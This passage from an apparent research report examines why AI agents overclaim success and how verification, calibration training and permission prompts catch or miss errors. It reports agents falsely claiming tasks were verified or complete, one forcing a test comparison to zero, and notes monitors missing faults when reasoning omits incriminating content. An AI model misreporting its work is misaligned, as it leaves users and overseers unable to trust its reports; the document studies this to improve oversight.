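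Giving the work to someone else reduces shared errors, but some remain. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority answer. The calculations behind this idea often assumed that the programs would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million test inputs.

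Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which loses precision when a computer rounds the numbers. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

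The experiment used one small program and student programmers, so the factor of ten does not carry over to AI agents. It does show that people who work separately can still fail in the same cases. An agent and a checker that run on the same model probably have more in common than the students did, since they learned from the same data.

### What agents expect of their own work

Another check is to ask an agent how likely its work is to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real programming problems that need changes to about four files on average. One agent wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code), and another agent on the same model estimated its chance of success. The second agent could read the files but not run any code, so its estimates reflect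 how well it could judge the work by reading alone.

Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates before the work, based on the task and the existing code, and again afterward, with the finished patch available. They also tried a version of the second review that asked the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | Actual success | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
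|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average is far too high, and the estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones, so a developer could not correct them just by subtracting a fixed amount. Kaddour and colleagues scored this separation using the same measure Advani used for AI judges, on which guessing scores 0.5. When shown the patch, GPT scored 0.58, Claude 0.55 and Gemini 0.51.

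The scores were slightly higher before the work, when the agents knew less, at 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewer starts from the plausible patch in front of it and stops thinking about what makes the task hard. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the hard part was knowing the setting's exact internal name without a reference. After reading the patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

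The example fits the explanation, but the numbers are too uncertain to confirm it. The 95% confidence intervals for Claude's scores before and after the work overlap (0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67). For Gemini, the comparison depends on only 22 successful patches. The difference was in the same direction for all three models but was not statistically significant for any of them. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger, because the gaps between the estimates and the actual success rates are large.

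Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the work, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 47%. A user who took such a drop as a warning could be misled, because estimates fell in successful and failed attempts alike, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones.

Asking reviewers to look for bugs made their estimates more accurate. In one task, a patch added a field to the list of data that a library website fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs read further, found that a later step would drop the field from the website's reply, and gave it 25%. This patch also failed. Across the three models, the share of failed patches given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%.

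A reviewer could get a better average simply by lowering all its estimates, and GPT seems to have done that. Its estimates fell by 11 percentage points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so the bug hunt didn't help a user tell them apart. Claude's fell by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that these two reviewers found some real faults, but even these differences could be due to chance. The bug hunt also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 a patch instead of $0.23.

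The study gives only limited support for using another company's model as the reviewer to avoid shared errors. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches higher than Gemini's (an average of 74% versus 51%), but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own (91% versus 72%), so the models did not consistently favor their own work. Agreement between models was also a poor sign of accuracy. Before the work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Most of that agreement probably reflects shared optimism, since each model predicted success on nearly every task.

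All three models date from late 2025, and current models solve more of these tasks, so the specific gaps are out of date. But a higher success rate would not by itself make an agent better at recognizing its remaining failures.

### Seeing a failure and explaining it away

An agent can also miss an error when the evidence is in front of it, as happened in the *RUIBench* robot tests. The judge that recognized most of Codex's false claims, from images that Codex had already received, ran on the same model as Codex. So the model was able to see these failures, but the agent that had done the work did not report them. (The result would mean less if the judge also rejected many real successes.)

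One reason is that the agents often didn't look at the results of their actions. For these false claims, Codex took no further observation after its last action in 92% of its cases, and Claude Code in 70% of its cases. On a real robot, Claude Code wrote a program that placed three dominoes, then declared the task complete without checking the spacing between them. It apparently inferred the result from what it had told the robot to do.

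The judge started fresh, with no such expectation to overcome. The reviewers in the programming study also started fresh but did badly, perhaps because they had to judge code rather than a photograph. A photograph shows directly whether a block is in the right place, while a reader of code has to work out what the code will do and can make the same wrong assumption as its author.

*RUIBench* also tested automatic checks on single actions, such as whether the gripper had really picked up an object. In 60 attempts without the checks, the agent claimed success in 14 of 16 failures (87.5%). In 60 attempts with them, it did so in 13 of 16 (81.2%), a difference too small to show that the checks helped. Such checks can miss a failed task because a robot can pick up and put down every block correctly and still build the wrong structure.

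In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how agents decide that they have finished. They compared combinations of models and harnesses and read all 45 failed attempts by one combination, the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness, at 63 difficult command-line tasks. Ten of the failures ended without a final report. In each of the other 35, the agent reported that it had verified all the requirements.

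The agents in this study responded well to errors that a tool reported. In ten pairs of runs, Li and colleagues found 192 signs of failure, such as error messages. In 133 cases the agent diagnosed the fault or fixed it directly, and this solved the problem 116 times. The final check was different because the tasks' real tests were hidden, so each agent had to decide for itself what would count as success.

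In one of the 35 cases, the agent had to design a simple game console whose video output matched a reference picture exactly. It had no copy of the picture, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the console's output with the model's. It made real repairs that cut the mismatch by a factor of more than 100. It then got the mismatch to zero by comparing frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the console, and reported a pixel-perfect result. The hidden test found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. The same AI model in another harness repaired the remaining defect and passed.

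The openJiuwen harness had asked the agent to check every requirement again before finishing. The agent took seven more turns to do this, but it used the same comparison and got zero again. In this combination, the request appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks, and it did not decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that Li and colleagues examined. This fits the table of repeated checks for cases where most of the remaining errors are shared, although the study covers only one combination, with one counted run per task.

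In three of the 35 cases, the agent noticed a discrepancy but dismissed it, blaming its own test, a problem it believed it had already fixed, or a fault that was there before it started. Each time, the hidden tests then failed on the problem it had dismissed.

An agent can go on making excuses like these for hours. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Code was training a model and monitoring its log file. The training crashed, and the file stopped growing at 12:57 p.m. Over the next eight hours or so, the agent checked the file at least six times and saw the same time stamp and size. It noticed that the time stamp was stuck, but it also saw that the computer was using more memory, and concluded that the output was probably waiting to be written. In another run, an agent saw empty logs, concluded that three jobs had failed, and canceled them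 after 52 minutes. Either a crash or a delay can leave a log empty or frozen, and neither agent made the further check that would have shown which had happened.

### Checks that depend less on the agent's beliefs

The result of a good check depends on the actual state of the system instead of the agent's interpretation. The simplest such check is to look at the database, file or service after an action instead of trusting the reply to the command, which may not match what happened. For example, a service may carry out a request and then lose the connection before it confirms. An agent that treats the missing reply as a failure and tries again may pay a customer twice.

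Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a layer of software that reads the state before it allows a second attempt. For each action, they wrote a postcondition, a condition that must hold afterward if the action has worked. For an invoice it was

row exists ∧ row's invoice number = requested number ∧ row's amount = requested amount

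The last two parts matter because an action can partly succeed. If a service creates the row but fails before filling in the amount, a check that only looks for a row will pass. The software returns true, false or unknown. If the result is unknown, because the change may not be visible yet, the software waits before checking again. It allows a retry only when the result is false, and it labels each request so that a service that recognizes the label won't carry out the same request twice.

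They tested this in a simulation with deliberately unreliable tools, running each setup 25 times. One task was to create a customer record, mark it active and send one welcome message. At the highest fault level, an agent that simply retried after errors succeeded in 64% of runs and repeated an action in 72%. With the state check, it succeeded in every run and repeated an action in 20%. For the invoice task, the check reduced the share of runs with a repeated action from 76% to 20%, and the success rate was already 96% without it.

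The comparison favors the check, because Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues had told the ordinary agent to retry without looking. In a separate experiment that shows the source of the benefit more clearly, the agent that retried blindly succeeded about 58% of the time. An agent that checked but could not retry succeeded about 80% of the time, and one that could retry after checking succeeded about 72% of the time. The last two figures are too close to rank on so few runs, but both suggest that most of the benefit came from reading the state. The experiments used a small model, two simple tasks and conditions written by hand, so they give little indication of how large the benefit would be in a real company's systems.

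An agent that checks the state of a system can still miss its own error if it reads the wrong thing or ignores what it reads. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, asked agents on seven models to copy a file to a named site in a real storage network and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program checked whether the whole file was there within 30 seconds. In 56 trials with no planted fault, 23 copies did not arrive in time. The agents reported 21 of those copies as complete, and in 20 of the 21 cases the agent had looked at the state of the system first.

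| What the agent did before its false report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Saw that nothing had arrived, and reported success anyway | 6 |
| Took the accepted transfer request as proof of arrival | 5 |
| Reported a copy that did arrive, but after the deadline | 5 |
| Read the total size of the folder instead of the size of the file | 4 |
| Did not look | 1 |

Orzechowski and colleagues then took the decision away from the agent. Before the task began, an operator set a deadline and a condition that the number of bytes at the target site must equal the original file's size. The separate program read the state every three seconds until the deadline, and the agent's report went through only if the condition had held. Otherwise, the program waited longer or sent the agent to try again, for example with the correct identifier for the site.

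Waiting matters because copies take time to appear. In 37 of the 56 trials, the file eventually reached the right place. None of the 37 had arrived after 10 seconds, 15 had after 20 seconds, and 33 had after 30. A single check at 10 seconds would have made all 37 look like failures. But waiting can't help if the agent has sent the file to the wrong place or never sent it, as happened in the other 19 trials.

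With the condition enforced, all 56 trials without a deliberate fault ended with the file in place, although 29 had failed at the first attempt. In another 56 trials, Orzechowski and colleagues delayed the transfers by 35 seconds, so every first attempt missed the deadline. Fifty-three of these trials recovered, and the other three ended with an open statement that the result was unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109 reports that the program had let through, which puts the true rate of such errors below about 3.4%. For the two models whose bills they could compare, the extra attempts added 5% to 17% to the cost.

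A condition written by someone else also helps an agent do the work. In another experiment, Orzechowski and colleagues told the agents the exact target, the condition and the deadline, and the number of copies that missed the deadline fell from 23 of 56 to 8. However, the agents still reported six of those eight as complete. Knowing the standard prevented many errors, but the agents did not apply it reliably to their own results. A program that compares two numbers avoids this problem because it can't dismiss a difference as unimportant.

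An AI judge that read the transcripts was a poor substitute for reading the state. It accepted none of the 23 late or missing copies, but it also failed to accept 20 of the 33 that had arrived in time. Monitoring the service for errors was too lenient, and passed 14 of the 23 late or missing copies. For instance, some agents had given a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the request and reported no error, but the file stayed where it was.

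### Conditions that nobody wrote

A program that enforces a condition checks only that condition. The storage test compared byte counts, so a corrupted file of the right length would pass. The later readings contradicted none of the 109 reports, but they also relied on byte counts and would not have revealed such a file either. Orzechowski and colleagues accept this limit and note that a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, would give stronger assurance if the operator included one.

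It is easy to leave out a requirement even in a small task. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues give a condition for activating a customer that requires only an active status and an activation date. The task also calls for exactly one welcome message, but a customer who received two, or none, would still satisfy the condition.

A check that a task is complete can usually be short, because the task specifies what should change, but nobody can list everything an agent must leave unchanged to avoid harm. The agent that emptied a user's source file after merging it passed every test of the merge. The tests would have caught the loss only if someone had thought to require that the source file keep its contents.

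Checking afterward is also too late when an action can't be undone. In the invented cloud deletion, a program could check afterward that the volume was gone and that a restorable backup remained. It would correctly report that the backup was missing, but the database would already be gone. A useful check would have to pass before the deletion, such as a trial restoration from storage outside the volume. An engineer who shared the agent's belief that the backups would survive would have no reason to add that check, unlike one who knew how the provider stores them.

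## Can agents be trained to claim no more than they have established?

An agent can avoid claiming too much by saying how likely it is to be right, or by saying what its claim rests on. Take the agent that wrote a script to keep 30 days of backups, on a server that makes a backup every hour. It could have reported its work in any of these ways:

- "The script works."
- "I am 80% confident that the script works."
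- "The script keeps the newest 30 backups. I ran it on 40 dummy files and 30 remained. I did not run it on the server."

The engineer can use the 80% to decide how much to spend on a check. If losing the older backups would cost $10,000, a 20% chance of failure is an expected loss of $2,000, so a $300 check looks like good value. But she can't tell from the number what to check. If she reads the agent's description of the test and knows that the server makes a backup every hour, she can see that 30 backups cover only 30 hours. The agent only had to describe what the script does and how it had tested it, which it could do without realizing that it had made an assumption.

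A statement of the basis is also easier to check in a single case than a percentage. The transcript shows whether the agent ran the script on 40 files, but it can't show whether 80% was the right number, because calibration can only be measured over many claims. A developer could train an agent on such statements by comparing each one with the transcript, much as Yang and colleagues' detector does. But the reader has to know enough to interpret the basis. A shop owner who doesn't know how often the server makes backups would find the 80% more useful, as would a manager deciding which of 500 reports to check.

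### How training can reward overclaiming

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. A common reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets the same reward as being wrong. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly gets an average reward of 0.05 by guessing and 0 by saying that it doesn't know.

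The incentive is worse if the reward depends on whether the work looks complete. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and the grader catches half of its false claims of success. If the agent always claims success, it earns 0.85 per task on average. If it admits every failure, it earns 0.70. The developer can change this by subtracting a penalty k whenever the grader catches a false claim. When the grader catches a share d of them, admitting a failure pays better only if

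k > (1 − d)/d

With half of the false claims caught, the penalty must exceed 1. With a tenth caught, it must exceed 9.

This calculation assumes that the agent knows it has failed. If it only suspects a failure, the reward needs to depend on the agent's stated confidence.

### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score does this. Let q be the confidence that the agent states, and let a be 1 if it turns out to be right and 0 if it turns out to be wrong. Its loss is (q − a)². If the agent is in fact right with probability p, its average loss is

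p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the term (q − p)² depends on what the agent says, and it is zero when q equals p. An agent that is right 60% of the time therefore loses least by stating 60% confidence.

| Stated confidence | Average loss when the agent is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the loss were the absolute difference between q and a, the same agent would lose 0.48 on average by saying 60% but only 0.40 by saying 100%, so training would teach it to exaggerate.

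The Brier score has a loophole if a developer uses it alone. A model can give an answer that it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence, and lose nothing. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by also rewarding correct answers:

reward = a − (q − a)²

A model that states its true probability of being right, p, then earns p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If that probability is 60%, the model earns an average of 0.36 by stating 60% and 0.20 by stating 100%, while a deliberate error earns 0. With the logarithmic score, another well-known proper rule, stating an honest 60% would earn about −0.07, so the model could do better by being wrong on purpose.

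Damani and colleagues used the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 questions that came with short passages of text. They removed some or all of the relevant passages from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have too little evidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other collections, including mathematics, science and trivia. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

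| | Accuracy, familiar questions | Calibration error, familiar questions | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar ones, it did much better than the ordinary reward, but stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. An agent's stated confidence therefore deserves less trust on a new kind of job, even if it was well calibrated during testing.

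Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped much less than the reward did. Damani and colleagues found that this instruction reduced the model's error on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model states while still reasoning.

These models answered questions whose correct answers were known. With an agent, somebody has to define success, and the agent will learn to predict whether its work meets that definition. Suppose the training test for the backup script is to run it on 40 dummy files and count what remains. An agent that says "95%" and passes this test 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated by the developer's measure, even if half of its scripts would fail on a real server. Calibration training, like a good final check, therefore needs a test that does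 not repeat the agent's mistakes.

### Predicting success at real work

Agents could perhaps become calibrated without special training, by seeing how their work turns out. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering models simulated contracts to solve programming problems. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. Contracts came in series of nine, and the model could see its earlier results when it decided whether to accept the next one. The researchers chose the problems so that a model could solve about half of them. A model that judged its own ability perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered, while one that accepted every contract would earn nothing.

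Every model stayed overconfident, predicting success more than half the time even after a run of failures. Some still learned to make money. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits had risen. It had become more selective but no better at telling which problems it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit was close to zero.

The models made roughly the decisions one would expect if they believed the probabilities they stated. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. If they are right, much of the models' overconfidence was sincere.

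In another experiment, the researchers gave ten models 499 larger programming tasks and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, but by the later steps their estimates separated the two groups less well than at the start. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others. Kaddour and colleagues also found overconfidence, although the estimates in their study fell partway through the work.

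The newest models in the contract and programming experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025, so newer models may be more or less overconfident. The results still suggest that seeing its own failures does not reliably correct an agent's overconfidence, at least within one conversation.

### Training a model to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI described a method that trains a model to report its own faults. After its main answer, the model writes a confession, an account of where it fell short of its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits can reduce the reward for its answer, which removes one reason to hide a fault.

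The method can reveal only faults that the model has noticed. A count of unconfessed faults therefore includes both those the model hid and those it did not notice.

If training punished every omission, a model that cannot tell which of its results are wrong might learn to look harder, but it might also learn to confess to faults it does not have. A more useful confession would list what the model did and did not check. The agent with the backup script knew of no fault to confess, but it could have reported that it never looked at the server's backup schedule.

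### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish some measurements of overclaiming in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of how often a model misrepresents its work at the end of a programming task, such as by falsely reporting that it completed or verified something. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the model needed an unavailable search tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra not to mention that the tool was missing. In an update on September 22, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its programming work nearly eight times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Sol.

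These ratios are OpenAI's own measurements, and a user can't tell from them how often to expect a false report. A fourfold improvement could be a fall from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%. OpenAI also chose the tasks because they were likely to bring out dishonest behavior, and ran them without the standard instructions that discourage such behavior in its products.

OpenAI's simulation of ordinary work shows a smaller improvement. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, had both models continue them with simulated tools, and used an AI monitor to flag misbehavior. Low-severity flags, which include overstated confidence and overclaimed success, fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. These flags also cover other faults, so the share of tasks with an overclaim was presumably lower.

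Part of the fall may come from weaker detection. The monitor relied largely on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. A monitor that checks the reasoning for bad intentions will probably also miss an agent that sincerely believes its false report. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not prove the model reliable in other settings.

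In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi summarizes Anthropic's system card for the model as showing better honesty across the board, especially in agentic work. Outsiders have criticized both Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's reassurance sometimes goes further than its evidence, partly because models may recognize that they are being tested. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

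### Calibrated and still unhelpful

A well-calibrated agent can still be wrong every time in one kind of case, like the agent that misjudged the backups at one provider. Suppose an agent performs 990 routine edits and ten deletions of customer data, states 99% confidence in each, and is wrong only about the ten deletions. Its average Brier loss is just 0.0099. Training on that score gives it very little incentive to learn to recognize the dangerous deletions, because doing so would improve the average by less than 0.01.

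A developer can correct for this by multiplying the loss on every deletion by, say, 100. The rule stays proper, because stating the true probability still gives the lowest average loss on each task. But somebody has to know in advance which tasks could do serious harm if they go wrong, and training has to include enough of them.

Calibration also doesn't stop an agent from hedging all the time. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks can report 80% confidence in every result and be perfectly calibrated, but its user learns nothing about which results to check. Warnings can also become too frequent to be useful. Suppose 200 of 10,000 proposed actions would do harm. An agent that warns about all 200 and about 5% of the harmless ones gives 690 warnings, of which 29% are right. A second agent that warns about all 200 and about 95% of the harmless ones gives 9,510 warnings, of which 2.1% are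 right, barely more than the 2% an engineer would find by picking actions at random. The formula for residual risk gives both agents a perfect score, since neither calls a harmful action safe.

Statements about the basis of a claim can become routine in the same way. An agent that ends every report with "I have not verified this in production" is telling the truth, but engineers will soon stop reading the sentence. A developer could reward a caveat only when it names a particular check that might change the user's decision. If the check is quick, the agent should run it. Reading the server's backup schedule might take one command, and the engineer would rather have a working script than an accurate note that the agent hadn't checked the schedule.

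## What does human approval add when the agent describes the risk?

An engineer can stop an action that an agent wrongly believes is safe if the agent's software asks her first, as many coding agents do through a permission prompt. How much this protects her depends on whether she knows, or can see in the prompt, something the agent has missed.

### What the engineer has besides the agent's word

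An approval begins when the agent picks an action and writes the call that would carry it out, often with a description and a risk rating. The harness holds the call and shows a person some or all of what the agent wrote. The harness runs the call if she accepts, but if she refuses, the agent has to find another way or give up. In the hypothetical cloud deletion, the engineer had five pieces of information available.

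| Information | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "This removes an unused volume. A backup from last night exists." | The agent |
| "Risk: low" | The agent |
| The exact call, with the volume's identifier | The harness, which copies what it is about to run |
| What she asked the agent to do | Her own memory |
| How the provider stores backups, and who else uses the volume | Her own knowledge, if she has it |

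The exact call is more reliable than the agent's description, because it determines what happens whatever the agent believes. But an approver learns little from an identifier such as `vol-7f3a` unless she looks up what the volume holds.

If a human approver relies only on the agent's description and risk rating, the data processing inequality implies that her decision can contain no more information about whether the action is harmful than the agent had. If she approves everything the agent calls safe, she approves every harmful action it mistakenly calls safe. She could refuse some of the actions it calls safe, but she would have no way to tell which ones are harmful.

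Suppose the approver knows, but the agent doesn't, that this provider deletes a volume's backups along with the volume. The agent's description mentions a volume and a backup, so she can see the problem and refuse. If the agent had written only "Clean up unused storage", she would have had no reason to think about the backups.

Now suppose the volume also holds the only copy of last year's invoices, which an accountant put there without telling anyone. Neither the agent nor the engineer knows this, so she approves the deletion for the same reason the agent proposed it. Anyone who reads the transcript later will see that the two agreed, although both were missing the same fact.

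The honest agent in the earlier example called 20 harmful actions safe out of 10,000 proposals. Suppose the engineer knows the fact the agent lacked in 10 of those cases, the prompt contains the detail she needs in half of the 10, and she reads one prompt in five carefully. She would then catch one of the 20. If every prompt contained the detail, she would catch two, and if she also read four prompts in five carefully, she would catch eight. She could not catch any of the other ten without a fact that neither she nor the agent has yet.

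### Who decides when to ask?

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked users by default to approve every file write and almost every shell command. The exceptions were a few commands that Anthropic considered safe, such as `echo` and `cat`, which normally just display text.

OpenHands, an open-source system for running coding agents, can use the model's own risk rating to decide whether to ask a person for approval. One of its documented security analyzers simply returns the risk level that the model wrote into its proposed action, which can be low, medium, high or unknown. OpenHands recommends review for medium-risk actions, but by default it asks a person only about those rated high or unknown.

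With this design, an honest error can remove the approval step. The agent in the earlier example noticed 180 of 200 harmful actions and raised 490 false alarms. If it rated all of these "high" and the rest "low", the engineer would get 670 prompts, none of them about the 20 harmful actions that the agent missed. The harness would run those automatically, so even a perfect reviewer could not stop them. The design does work when the agent recognizes a gap in its knowledge. An agent that rated the cloud deletion "unknown" because it hadn't found out where the backup was would have triggered a prompt.

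Other warnings come from the tool's supplier, who can attach hints to the tool under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting AI models to tools. A blog post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains the four hints about behavior: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with outside systems. If a supplier gives no hints, the specification's default is the worst case for all four, but not every client (the software on the agent's side) follows this strictly. The specification also recommends that a human always be in the loop, but leaves the form of approval open.

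The Model Context Protocol specification tells clients not to trust hints about a tool's behavior unless they trust the server that provides the tool. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. Nothing enforces a hint, so a tool marked read-only can still delete files.

Even a correct hint may not answer the engineer's question, because it describes the tool, not the particular call. A tool for deleting volumes is marked destructive whether the volume is empty or holds the only copy of a database. In an earlier draft of the post, the Model Context Protocol project also described a proposed hint that would distinguish moving something to the trash from deleting it permanently, but that hint too would describe only the tool.

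### How carefully do people read the prompts?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97%. These rates do not show that users are careless, because if 2% of proposed actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still accept 98%. To measure how well people review, researchers need to know which actions are dangerous.

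Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

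Anthropic gave the same commands to the AI classifier behind auto mode, which approves or blocks actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The testers had refused six of the 116 that it let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

The company had an interest in this result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than an engineer on her company's servers and knew less about what they were protecting. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and an honest error is probably harder to catch because it usually looks routine.

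Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used the two modes for different work.

Many people stop reviewing individual actions. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically.

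According to The Decoder's report on another Anthropic study, new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in afterwards can work well for a mistake in a draft, but it is too late for a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took seconds.

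Researchers noticed the same difficulty in earlier kinds of automation. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later researchers found that people monitor reliable machines less closely, and described automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for other information. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010.

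### Plans and processes that look reasonable

People can also read a proposal carefully and still miss what is wrong with it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent first wrote a plan. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some neither.

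On the three tasks with flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of participants, depending on the group, were right about whether to trust the plan, compared with 75% to 97% on the tasks with sound plans. Being involved did not make people better judges, and letting them edit the plan could make the result worse. When the agent then ran the plan automatically, it set an alarm correctly for 95% of those who had left the plan alone and 75% of those who could edit it.

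One of the flaws was hard to see. The plan for two currency transactions put both into a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan itself looked fine. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, so current agents would probably write fewer flawed plans.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. In one session, a participant read in the agent's log that a food order contained three items and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

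In a second study, 12 people judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They identified 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A third study tested a new display based on that list. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they felt more confident when they missed an error.

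The engineer needed a list of assumptions before the cloud deletion, especially one that included "the backup is stored separately". But in the second study the researchers wrote the lists by hand, and an agent can list only the assumptions it notices. They also relied on the agent's log to mark requirements as met, even if the log was wrong, so a summary made this way repeats the agent's honest errors.

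Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people notice faults without a warning sign. They gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. An engineer who approves an action in advance is in a similar position, because nothing has failed yet.

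### Showing the effects

Some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to judge the action. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but anyone who approves it approves whatever the script contains. A better prompt would list the files or records that the action will change, based on information from the system instead of the agent.

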